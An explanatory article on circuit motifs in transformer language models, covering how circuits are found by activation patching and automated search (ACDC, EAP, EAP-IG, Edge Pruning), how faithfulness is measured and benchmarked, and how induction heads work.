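# Circuit motifs in transformers: how recurring subgraphs are found, tested and compared across models

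## What a circuit motif is

A circuit motif is a small arrangement of computing parts that recurs in neural networks. The term is used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of trained networks' weights and internal activity to work out how they arrive at their answers. A circuit is the part of a network that accounts for one behaviour, such as continuing a repeated phrase, and a motif is a pattern that several circuits share. Most of the networks studied are transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. If the same motifs form in every transformer, researchers can apply findings from a small model to a large one instead of studying each new model from scratch.

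### Inside a transformer

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The name " Ralph" with a space in front may be a single token, while "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph splits into "R" and "alph". The model looks up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each token. A stack of layers then modifies these vectors, and an unembedding matrix turns the last token's vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

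Each layer has two parts, an attention sublayer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and neither replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to that vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the state after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k),$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and the other terms are the outputs of the sublayers so far. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that changes little in the argument. The usual name for this running sum is the residual stream, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their account of the transformer around it. A component "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" to it by adding a vector. Whatever an early layer writes stays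 available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

An MLP works on one token position at a time. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Only attention moves information between positions. An attention sublayer consists of several heads that run in parallel, and their outputs are added together.

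A head does two separable things, and each depends on its own product of weight matrices. The first is to settle how much each position attends to each earlier one. From the vector $x_i$ at the current position the head computes a query, $W_Q x_i$, and from the vector $x_j$ at an earlier position a key, $W_K x_j$. The dot product of the two is a score,

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j,$$

and softmax turns the scores into attention weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. The product $W_Q^\top W_K$ is the head's QK matrix. The second thing is to settle what moves once the head attends somewhere. The head adds $\sum_j A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$ to the current position, and $W_O W_V$ is its OV matrix.

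Elhage and colleagues give an example from models with a single attention layer and no MLPs, where a head's QK and OV matrices, multiplied out with the embedding and unembedding, become tables with a row and a column for every token. A head that helps complete "keep … in mind" has a large QK entry for the pair "in" and "keep", so at "in" it attends back to "keep". It also has a large OV entry from "keep" to "mind", which raises the logit of "mind". If the same head also helps complete "keep … at bay", its OV entries for "keep" might be +3 for "mind" and +2 for "bay", and its attention to "keep" might be 0.8 from "in" and 0.6 from "at" (these numbers are invented). At "in" the head then adds 2.4 to the logit of "mind" and 1.6 to that of "bay"; at "at" it adds 1.8 and 1.2. The ratio is the same both times because the OV table depends only on the source token and the QK table can only scale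 the result. A head that promotes both correct phrases must therefore also promote "keep in bay" and "keep at mind", and Elhage and colleagues frequently found errors of this kind in the weights.

In a transformer with two or more layers, a head can use the output of heads in earlier layers, which Elhage and colleagues call composition. When an earlier head's output feeds into a later head's queries or keys (Q- and K-composition), it affects where the later head attends. When it feeds into the values (V-composition), it affects what the later head copies, and the pair behaves much like one additional head.

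### From network to circuit

The additive structure makes it easy to redraw the model as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component can read another's output. For a single prediction, information flows only from earlier components to later ones, so the graph is directed and acyclic. It is also very dense. A model with twelve layers of twelve heads has 144 heads and 12 MLPs, which together with the embedding and the output make 158 nodes. Every pair of nodes has an edge except pairs of heads in the same layer, which gives 11,611 edges, or 32,491 if one counts a head's query, key and value inputs separately.

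A circuit is a subgraph of this graph, made up of nodes and edges chosen because together they account for one behaviour. The definition comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on image classifiers. There, the nodes were features, which are directions in a layer's activity that respond to something recognisable, such as a curve, and the edges were the weights between them. Later researchers widened the definition to include graphs whose nodes are whole components such as heads (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*). Both definitions are still in use, and they tend to go with different questions. Barez and colleagues distinguish work that seeks the smallest set of components able to reproduce a behaviour over a dataset of prompts from work that traces features through the model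 on a single prompt. To find out which nodes and edges matter, researchers intervene on the model, for instance by switching a component off.

### Two senses of "motif"

The word "motif" came to interpretability from biology, where it has a statistical meaning. In *Network motifs*, Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues (2002) defined motifs as patterns of connection that occur significantly more often in a network than in randomised versions of it. They first listed every connected subgraph of three or four nodes; there are 13 possible three-node types. They then generated random networks in which each node kept its number of incoming and outgoing edges, so that a few highly connected nodes could not produce a spurious result. For four-node patterns, the random networks also preserved the counts of all three-node patterns. A pattern qualified as a motif if the probability that a randomised network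 contained at least as many copies as the real one was below 0.01.

The best-known result is the feedforward loop, in which X connects to Y and Z, and Y also connects to Z. It appears 40 times in the gene-regulation network of the bacterium *E. coli*, compared with about 7 times in the randomised networks. Milo and colleagues also found it over-represented among the neurons of a nematode worm and under-represented in food webs. They conjectured that the loop might filter out brief, accidental signals, but their test shows only how often the loop occurs. They acknowledged that their method would miss patterns that are functionally important but not statistically significant.

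Olah and colleagues borrowed the word "motif" and changed its meaning. Their glossary defines a circuit motif as a recurring abstract pattern found in circuits, and does not mention chance or comparison with a random network. One of their examples is "unioning over cases". In the image classifier InceptionV1, one set of units detects dog heads that face left and a mirrored set detects those that face right. The two pathways inhibit each other over several layers, then both feed units that respond to dog heads facing either way. A person recognises this motif by what it accomplishes. Another example, superposition, is hardly a wiring pattern. In this case, the network spreads its representation of cars over neurons that mainly detect other things, particularly dogs.

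Neither sense implies the other. A feedforward loop may be common in a network but have no identifiable function. Two heads that work together on a recognisable task may occur only once in each of fifty models. The pair is then a clear motif in the functional sense, but counting subgraphs within any one model would not show that it recurs.

Most research on language models uses the functional sense and seldom counts subgraphs. Elhage and colleagues, for instance, looked for "simple algorithmic patterns, motifs, or frameworks" in tiny transformers that would apply to larger ones, and they did so by reading weights. One obstacle to counting is that neural networks are dense. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a talk on vision networks, pointed out that the traditional study of motifs relies on very sparse graphs, and left open whether neural networks allow anything analogous.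 The *E. coli* network has 519 edges among 424 nodes, a little over one per node. The twelve-layer transformer above has more than seventy per node, and any three components from three different layers automatically form a feedforward loop. A count on that graph would measure only the architecture, not what the model had learned. Counting becomes informative only after researchers discard most of the edges, and the result then depends partly on how they choose which ones to discard.

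### The universality hypothesis

Whether motifs in the functional sense deserve the name depends on how widely they recur. Olah and colleagues' universality hypothesis is that "[a]nalogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." It is the third of three claims that they called deliberately speculative.

Their evidence was thin, and they called it anecdotal. They had seen two kinds of low-level feature, curve detectors and detectors of a boundary between coarse and fine texture, in several vision architectures, including AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, and in models trained on pictures of places instead of objects. Better evidence, they said, would require carefully characterising several features, finding each of them in many models, and showing that the same weights connect them in each. Correlated activity between units in two networks is not enough, since a detector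 of fur and a detector of dogs' bodies would be highly correlated but still be different things. Even finding the same features in many models would not guarantee that they were connected in the same way.

Olah and colleagues wrote that if the hypothesis held in its strongest form, researchers could compile a periodic table of visual features, but that if it were mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. Findings might also fail to carry over between language models, and Rai and colleagues observe that many findings about circuits come from toy or small models.

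Barez and colleagues divide the universality hypothesis in two. Weak universality means that models converge on the same algorithms or computational patterns, even if each model encodes them differently. Strong universality means that their internal representations also converge. They interpret recurring attention patterns, features and circuits as support for the weak version. In their view, the evidence for the strong version comes mostly from measures of similarity between representations, and recent studies have found those results fragile.

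### Role, wiring and algorithm

Two models can have "the same circuit" in three senses. Their circuits may contain parts that do the same job (recurrence of role), those parts may connect in the same way (recurrence of wiring), or the circuits as a whole may carry out the same procedure (recurrence of algorithm).

The simplest example is the induction circuit, a pair of attention heads that continues repeated text. At each position, the first head records which token came just before. The second head uses these records to find the position after an earlier occurrence of the current token, and predicts the token at that position. Those are the two heads' roles. The wiring is the edge from the first head's output to the second head's keys, and the algorithm is to find the previous occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

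Matching behaviour does not establish any of the three. Elhage and colleagues saw heads in their one-layer models that, at the fragment "R", attend back to an earlier " Ralph" and predict "alph". This looks like an induction circuit continuing a name, but it is the work of a single head, with no composition. The head relies on stored entries for that particular name, so it cannot continue a sequence it has not memorised.

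*Graph and Network Theory* (Estrada, 2013) defines two directed graphs as isomorphic if their nodes can be paired so that the edges agree in number and direction. This is an exact test of whether two circuits have the same wiring, but a weak one for small circuits. Every chain of two heads is isomorphic to every other, whatever the heads do, so a claim that wiring recurs means little until the nodes are also matched by role.

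Heads in separately trained models cannot be matched by name. Researchers usually label a head by its layer and its number within the layer, both counted from zero, so head 5.1 is the second head in the sixth layer. The number within the layer is arbitrary, because the outputs of the heads in a layer are summed, and swapping two heads together with their weights leaves the model's computation unchanged. Twelve heads can be ordered in 479,001,600 ways in each layer, and the random starting weights determine which ordering training arrives at. Individual coordinates of the residual stream do not correspond between models either. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one can rotate the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour.

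The order of layers does affect the computation, but a head only needs to come before the heads that use its output. That output persists in the residual stream, so the head can be one layer earlier or six. Models of different depths also have no one-to-one match between their layers. We can reasonably expect the order of the parts to recur across models, and perhaps their approximate relative depth.

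How far head numbers can serve as a guide therefore depends on what a comparison varies.

| What varies | What stays the same | Do head numbers correspond? |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The model and the task; only the wording of the prompt changes | Yes |
| Tasks | The model | Yes |
| Training time | The training run, sampled at different moments | Yes, though a head's role may change |
| Random seed | The design and the training data; the starting weights differ | No |
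| Size | The general design, and often the data | No |
| Model family | The basic transformer plan | No |
| Architecture | At most the task and the data | No; there may be no attention heads |

Comparing two models that differ only in their random seed isolates the effect of chance in training. Model families differ in their training data, in how they split text into tokens, and often in their components. Llama 3, for example, uses attention in which groups of heads share their keys and values, and DeepSeek-V3 replaces the single MLP in most layers with a set of MLPs, only some of which are active for a given token. A circuit found in both families must be robust to all of these differences together, but if it is missing from one, any of them could be the cause.

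## How circuits are found and tested

Head numbers do not carry over from one model to another, so researchers have to find a circuit in each model before they can compare them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual manual procedure in five steps: choosing a behaviour, deciding what counts as a node and an edge, locating the parts that matter, working out what each one does, and testing the result. Researchers often go back and forth between locating parts and interpreting them before they settle on a circuit. Choices at every step can change the outcome, so when two models seem to have different circuits, the cause may be the procedure rather than the models.

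### Choosing the prompts and the metric

Most circuit studies examine a behaviour that shows in a single predicted token, such as completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Switching components off in turn can reveal which ones affect the answer, but components that process English sentences or statements about places could appear as important as those that retrieve the city.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" to explain why researchers pair a clean prompt with a corrupted one that differs in a single respect. Replacing the clean prompt with "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, while translating it into Italian would change only the language.

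The choice of prompt pair limits what an experiment can detect. Comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" can reveal the components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not a component that prepares the model to name a country, since that component behaves the same way on both prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda advise using small differences between prompts during exploration, to isolate what a component tracks. To confirm a finished circuit, they advise varying everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

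A common metric is the logit difference, here the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out, and the metric can detect effects too small to change the model's answer. Some researchers instead use KL divergence, which measures how much the model's whole next-token probability distribution has changed, including changes unrelated to the two cities.

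### What to put in a component's place

Ablating a component means overwriting its output, and the result depends on the replacement. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of prompts, and resampling ablation uses its output on another prompt. In an invented example, a head always adds about 10 units along some direction of the residual stream: 10.5 when the answer is Rome and 9.5 when it is Paris. Later layers have adapted to the constant 10. On a Rome prompt, zero ablation removes that constant along with the extra half unit that indicates Rome, so it may break the model for reasons unrelated to cities. Mean ablation replaces 10.5 with 10, and resampling from a prompt whose answer is Paris replaces it with 9.5.

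Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, consider mean and resample ablation more principled than zero ablation because both delete information that varies across the prompts and preserve what is constant, whereas zeros can push the model far from its normal range of activity. A mean can also be a value that no single prompt would produce. Resampling avoids this by using a value the component does produce, although that value may never normally occur together with the activations in the rest of the model.

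### Patching in both directions

Resampling from a chosen corrupted prompt is one form of activation patching, which can also insert clean outputs into a run on the corrupted prompt. The researcher first runs the model on the clean and corrupted prompts separately, storing every component's output. In a third run, the model receives one of the two prompts again, but the researcher replaces one component's output with the one stored from the other prompt, and all later components recompute from there.

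Say the logit difference is 4.0 on the Colosseum prompt and −1.0 on the Louvre prompt, where the model rightly leans towards Paris. The researcher runs the Louvre prompt with one head's output copied from the Colosseum run, and the difference rises to 2.5. The normalised effect is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

$$\frac{2.5-(-1.0)}{4.0-(-1.0)}=\frac{3.5}{5.0}=0.7.$$

A value of 0 would mean that the patch did nothing, and 1 that it fully restored the clean behaviour.

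Denoising copies a component's activation from the clean run into the corrupted run to test whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies in the other direction to test whether the component is necessary to maintain it. For example, noising one head might lower the logit difference from 4.0 to only 3.0, a loss of 0.2 of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs.

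Both results can be correct, and Heimersheim and Nanda explain such cases with logic gates. If the answer requires both A and B, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one doesn't restore it because the other is still corrupted. If either A or B is enough, denoising one restores the answer, and noising one does no harm because the other still works. The head in the example behaves more like one input to an OR gate. In transformers, a head forms an AND with an earlier head it depends on, and an OR with a redundant backup.

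Denoising can also make one component look sufficient when it depends on others. In a toy circuit that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". Restoring only the neuron's clean output recovers the answer, because that output was computed in the clean run from information about both words. Noising shows that the head and the embeddings of both words are also necessary.

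Backup heads can reverse the apparent order of importance. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) noised groups of heads in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit. The usual test case for these methods is this circuit's task, in which the model must pick the right one of two names. The heads that normally supply the name scored 0.14 and their backups 0.74. When the researchers also held samples of later components at their original values, so that these could not compensate, the main heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

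### Patching a single connection

These experiments identify which components are involved, but not how they are connected. Patching head A changes the input of every later component that reads from it. If head B is one of those, A may affect the answer only through B, or A may write to the output directly while B reads from A and only strengthens or weakens the signal. Patching A and then B does not distinguish between these two cases.

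Path patching isolates a connection from component A by changing what one chosen component receives from A while everything else still receives A's original output. If the model's answer changes when only the direct route from A to the output carries A's activation from another prompt, the direct connection exists. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with large units such as whole layers, then testing single heads, and using path patching last. A claim that two models share the connections between components, and not just the components, needs evidence from path patching.

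### Screening heads by attention pattern

Patching shows that a head matters without showing what it does. The natural next step is to look at where the head attends, and researchers can also use attention patterns to pick out candidates before any patching. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, gives each head a selectivity score for a given pattern, such as attention to the previous token:

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\text{attention to the target positions}}{1/(T-k)},$$

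where $T$ is the number of tokens in the context and $k$ the number of target positions. In a sequence of 256 tokens with one target, the denominator is 1/255, so a head that puts 40% of its attention on the target scores 102. Xu's threshold for a candidate induction head is 50.

A high score doesn't show that the model uses the information the head retrieves. The head's OV matrix may copy something irrelevant to the task, or later components may not use what it copies. The researcher therefore has to ablate the candidate heads and compare the result with a control, because removing any few heads from an important layer could impair the model. For the control, Xu ablates randomly chosen non-candidate heads, matching the number of candidates in each layer. Xu also ablates every head in those layers as an upper bound.

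In a 51-million-parameter model trained to recall a code word from earlier in the text, ablating the four candidate heads cut accuracy from about 0.96 to 0.20. Ablating four random heads from the same layer made no difference. Xu's induction tests on billion-parameter models are harder to interpret, because those models got only 1% to 5% of the synthetic sequences right before any ablation, so their accuracy could not fall much further.

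### Automated search

Patching every connection soon becomes impractical, since testing the 32,491 edges of a twelve-layer model on 100 prompt pairs would take more than three million runs. Conmy and colleagues (2023) automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It starts from the full graph and works backwards from the output (*IBCircuit*, 2026). At each edge, it substitutes the corrupted signal and measures the change in the metric. If the metric stays within a set tolerance of the full model's value (*CircuitKIT*, 2026), ACDC deletes the edge and tests the next one on the reduced graph.

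ACDC's search is greedy, so when edges are redundant, the result depends on the order in which it tests them. If either of two edges is enough, ACDC deletes the one it tests first and then has to keep the other. Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that small differences in the prompts can change which edge is deleted, so repeated searches can return different circuits for the same computation.

Edge attribution patching (EAP), from Syed and colleagues (2023), estimates every edge's effect at once. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, write the approximation for an edge $e$ from component $u$ to component $v$ as

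$$M(x \mid e=e_{x'})-M(x)\;\approx\;(z_u^*-z_u)^\top\,\nabla_v M(x).$$

The left side is the true effect, which is the metric $M$ on the clean prompt $x$ when edge $e$ carries the signal from the corrupted prompt $x'$, minus the unpatched metric. On the right, $z_u$ and $z_u^*$ are the clean and corrupted outputs of $u$, and the gradient $\nabla_v M(x)$ measures how much the metric would change for a very small change in the input to $v$. The estimate is the activation difference times the gradient. A single backward pass computes all the gradients, so the number of passes does not grow with the number of edges.

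EAP's estimate is inaccurate where the metric is not linear in the edge's activation. Suppose an edge carries a single number $a$, and the metric is $4a$ up to $a=1$ and stays at 4 beyond that. The value of $a$ is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. Patching the edge lowers the metric by 4, but the gradient at $a=3$ is zero, so EAP gives the edge an importance of zero.

EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), from Hanna and colleagues (2024), replaces that one gradient with an average along the path between the two prompts:

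$$(z_u^*-z_u)^\top\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_v M(x_i),$$

where the $x_i$ are $m$ blends of the clean and corrupted input embeddings. Applied to the example with five evenly spaced points (0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0), the gradient is 4 at the first and zero at the rest. The average is 0.8, and multiplying by the difference of −3 gives −2.4. That is still short of −4, but the edge no longer looks irrelevant, and more points bring the estimate closer. A variant blends activations inside the model instead of inputs, which multiplies the cost by the number of layers.

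Both methods usually add up an edge's scores over all token positions, which can distort the ranking. An edge that helps at one position and hurts at another may score near zero, while an edge with a slight effect everywhere rises to the top. Haklay and colleagues measured this cancellation on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. When they summed absolute scores, so that nothing could cancel, 17.1% of the top 1% of edges changed, compared with only 3.9% when they repeated one method on different subsets of the data.

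Edge Pruning (Bhaskar and colleagues, 2024) is one of a family of methods that learn a mask over the graph instead of scoring edges one by one. Each edge gets an adjustable value between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, an edge at 0.3 carries 30% of its normal signal and 70% of the corrupted one. Gradient descent adjusts all the values together, with one penalty for departing from the full model's output and another for keeping too many edges. At the end, each edge is either kept or removed. Because the edges change together, the method can in principle account for how they interact. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) object that the two penalties must be carefully balanced and that a circuit of a different size needs a new training run. Their method, MAttr, picks a random circuit size at each training step, so one run ranks all the components.

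All of these methods look for a small circuit in a model that nobody trained to have one. Gao and colleagues (2025) instead train transformers with mostly zero weights, which leaves far fewer connections to search. A circuit found in such a model is direct evidence only about that model, and an ordinary transformer may solve the same task differently.

### Testing the whole circuit

A proposed circuit should reproduce the behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. This property is faithfulness, and Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define it as

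$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference for the circuit $C$, for the full network $N$ and for the network with every component ablated, $\varnothing$. If the full network scores 4.0, the ablated one −1.0 and the circuit 3.5, faithfulness is 0.9. It can exceed 1, because a circuit that omits the parts that work against the right answer will favour that answer more strongly than the model does.

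Faithfulness alone is not enough, because the whole network is perfectly faithful to itself. Wang and colleagues (2023), who traced the indirect-object circuit, added two criteria. A circuit is complete if it includes everything the model uses for the task, including backup parts. To test this, they removed the same parts from the circuit and from the full model and checked that the two still behaved alike. A circuit is minimal if it has no unnecessary parts. For each part, there must be some set of other parts that can be removed first so that removing this part makes a clear difference. Many researchers test only faithfulness, and a circuit that passes may still lack necessary parts or contain unnecessary ones.

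Even faithfulness has no fixed meaning. Miller and colleagues list six choices behind every score:

- how finely to divide the model;
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths;
- what value to substitute;
- at which token positions to intervene;
- whether to destroy the clean signal or to restore it in a corrupted run;
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it.

Researchers compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all six methodological choices the same way. When they tested published circuits, seemingly minor changes to these choices greatly affected the scores. They concluded that a score reflects the method as well as the circuit, and that the ablation partly determines which task the circuit has to perform.

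The choice between testing nodes and testing edges matters most when comparing how circuits are wired. Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. A node test leaves every outgoing edge of an included head intact, even those the proposed circuit excludes. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared the two kinds of test in five Pythia models and found that preserving all the outgoing edges made circuits look more accurate than they were. Passing only a node test is therefore evidence about which components take part, but much weaker evidence about how they connect.

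Shi and colleagues (2024) turned such criteria into formal statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite this work as evidence that many published circuits fail strict tests of sufficiency and necessity.

The better of two circuits may also get the lower faithfulness score. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size. They computed each circuit's faithfulness from the KL divergence on one set of prompts, then measured how well it reproduced the model's behaviour on fresh prompts, in most tasks by counting matching answers. Among circuits found by EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and a mask-learning method, the circuit that did worse on the fresh prompts had the higher faithfulness in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, even with resampling ablation.

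Geng and colleagues compared altered versions of published circuits with one another and found reversals, in which the higher-scoring circuit was less accurate. For the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete a date range with a later year, the reversal rate was 4.4% under resampling and 53.4% under zero ablation. In the zero-ablation reversals, the higher-scoring circuit was less accurate by an average of 25.5 percentage points. Geng and colleagues attribute this to ablation feeding the remaining parts inputs that they would not normally receive, which some circuits handle better than others. Restoring selected signals from the intact model corrected 96 of the 100 reversals chosen for the test.

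Some of the disagreement is expected, because a slight shift in probability near a tie can flip an answer, while a much larger shift elsewhere leaves it unchanged. Their check on fresh prompts also relied on resampling, so the problem affected it too. But neither point explains why changing only the ablation would raise the rate from 4.4% to 53.4%.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also test specificity, or whether removing a circuit damages its own task more than other tasks. In Qwen3-1.7B, removing the heads that EAP-IG ranked highest disrupted the intended task about as much as removing the best method's choice in four cases out of five. But in three of the five, it did more damage to the other tasks on average. EAP-IG also tended to rank the same heads highest across tasks, with an average overlap between tasks of 0.28, compared with 0.12 for exact patching of each head. Some of the apparent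 reuse of heads across tasks may therefore come from a method that favours generally important heads.

### How the methods compare

Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare discovery methods on the same tasks and models. The four tasks are identifying indirect objects, doing arithmetic, answering multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and answering school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Each method produces circuits of increasing size, starting at 0.1% of the model's edges, and the benchmark plots faithfulness against size.

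Two metrics summarize that curve. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. A method whose circuits had a faithfulness of 1.5 at every size would have a CPR of 1.5, better than the 1.0 of circuits that perfectly matched the model, but its CMD would be 0.5 instead of 0.

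These are some of the CMD scores that Mueller and colleagues report. All use resampling from a corrupted prompt, and a dash means that the method required too much compute to run.

| Method | GPT-2 small, indirect object | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, indirect object | Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | Llama 3.1 8B, harder science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
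| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| Attribution patching of whole nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| Uniform gradient sampling (a learned mask) | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – |

EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average on both measures. Circuits made of whole nodes did badly, because including a head brings in all of its outgoing edges. Exact patching did poorly on Qwen-2.5, which is surprising because EAP and EAP-IG only approximate what it computes. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they could not run it on enough examples, and that effects measured one edge at a time may not predict what happens when many edges are removed at once.

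A competition on the benchmark later that year included Edge Pruning, which was not among the original entries. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that one team used EAP-IG's scores as the starting point for Edge Pruning and averaged the result with three variants of EAP. This raised CPR on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small to 2.43, from 1.85 for EAP-IG with blended inputs alone. Another team improved EAP-IG by discarding edges whose estimated effect changed sign from one sample of prompts to the next.

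In September 2026 Arora and colleagues reported that MAttr led the public leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Circuits that matched the model at every size would score about 1, so many of MAttr's circuits must favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does. Arora and colleagues criticise CPR because these high values can offset failures at other circuit sizes. They also point out that the largest circuits contribute most of the area that CPR measures. A random ranking scores about 0.25 only because its circuits improve as they grow from half the model to the whole.

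Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared their own rival method with MAttr on circuits made of whole components, and found that MAttr's higher CPR came mostly from this excess. Summed over twelve model-task combinations, 1 − CMD was 9.1 for their method and 1.0 for MAttr, although MAttr's circuits recovered the behaviour at smaller sizes. MAttr's lead is therefore good evidence that it finds parts that promote the right answer, but not that its circuits behave like the model. *CircuitKIT*, which predates both methods, recommends EAP-IG as the default.

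## Induction heads

The induction circuit is a pair of attention heads that continues repeated text. After a sequence of the form A B … A, it raises the probability of B, whatever tokens A and B are. The later of the two heads is called the induction head. Researchers have looked for this circuit in dozens of transformers. In the smallest ones, they can read the connections between the heads directly from the weights, which avoids the problem of different faithfulness scores giving conflicting results.

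### How the two heads work

Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and, some sentences later, "Mrs" again, and that each word is a single token. The circuit predicts "Dursley" in three steps:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it. At "Dursley" it copies the identity of "Mrs" into the residual stream, in directions separate from those that hold the current token. The stream at that position now contains both the token and its predecessor.
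2. In a later layer, at the second "Mrs", the induction head computes its query from the current token and its keys from the stored predecessors. The key at "Dursley" matches, so the head attends there.
3. The induction head's OV matrix copies the token at that position, which raises the logit of "Dursley".

When there is no earlier occurrence to match, the head usually attends to the first token of the text and adds almost nothing.

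An induction head cannot work without a head in an earlier layer. An attention score depends only on the vectors at the two positions it compares, and the vector at "Dursley" contains no information about the preceding "Mrs" until the earlier head adds it. Ordinary one-layer transformers therefore have no induction heads.

The dependence is a case of K-composition, and it shows in the weights. Suppose the previous-token head (head 1) always attends exactly one position back, and ignore all other heads. The induction head (head 2) then computes its key at position $j$ from $x_j + W_{OV}^{(1)}x_{j-1}$. If its query comes from the current token alone, the attention score is

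$$s_{ij}=x_i^\top W_{QK}^{(2)}\,x_j\;+\;x_i^\top W_{QK}^{(2)}W_{OV}^{(1)}\,x_{j-1}.$$

The second term compares the current token with the one before position $j$. For induction, the product $W_{QK}^{(2)}W_{OV}^{(1)}$ has to give high scores when those two tokens are the same.

Elhage and colleagues measured the strength of such a connection with a composition score,

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)}W_{OV}^{(1)}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)}\rVert_F\;\lVert W_{OV}^{(1)}\rVert_F},$$

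where the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For Q-composition, the transpose of $W_{QK}^{(2)}$ takes its place in the formula, and for V-composition the later head's OV matrix does.

A toy residual stream with four coordinates illustrates the K-composition score. With a vocabulary of two tokens, the first two coordinates hold the current token and the last two hold the previous one. The previous-token head copies coordinates 1 and 2 into 3 and 4, and the induction head compares coordinates 1 and 2 at the query position with 3 and 4 at the key position. The matrices for these two operations each have two entries equal to 1, as does their product. All three norms are therefore √2, and the score is √2/(√2 × √2), or about 0.71. The Q-composition score for the same pair of heads is zero because the induction head's query does not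 read the coordinates that the previous-token head writes to.

Unrelated matrices also overlap somewhat by chance. For randomly oriented matrices, the score is about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in a stream of $d$ dimensions, which is 0.5 in the toy example and 0.04 in a stream of 768 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues therefore subtracted the average score of random matrices of the same shape.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" examined a two-layer model without MLPs, in which all the induction heads in the second layer had strong K-composition with a single previous-token head in the first. A later correction fixed a bug in the code behind the paper's composition diagram. The corrected diagram still shows this result, but it shows more composition overall, and two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. Describing the circuit as exactly two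 heads is therefore a simplification, even in a very small model.

A high composition score shows only that one head reads what another writes, not that it checks whether tokens match. Elhage and colleagues tested for matching and copying using the eigenvalues of the combined matrices, which are mostly positive when a matrix maps tokens to themselves. In the induction heads, the eigenvalues were strongly positive for both. The heads also worked on random tokens repeated three times, where memorised word pairs could not have helped.

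Induction heads can also work through Q-composition. In a model that adds position embeddings to the residual stream, such as GPT-2, an earlier head can find the last occurrence of the current token and pass on its position. The later head then uses that position in its query to attend to the token that follows. Models with rotary attention, such as Pythia, cannot use this mechanism because they apply position information only inside the attention calculation. Two models can therefore both have induction heads without having the same circuit.

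### An abrupt change early in training

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with about 13 billion parameters. It defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens, because reading the wiring from the weights is much harder in models with many layers and MLPs. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and must raise that token's logit (copying). The definition does not mention a previous-token head, so heads that meet it in two models share a role but may be wired differently.

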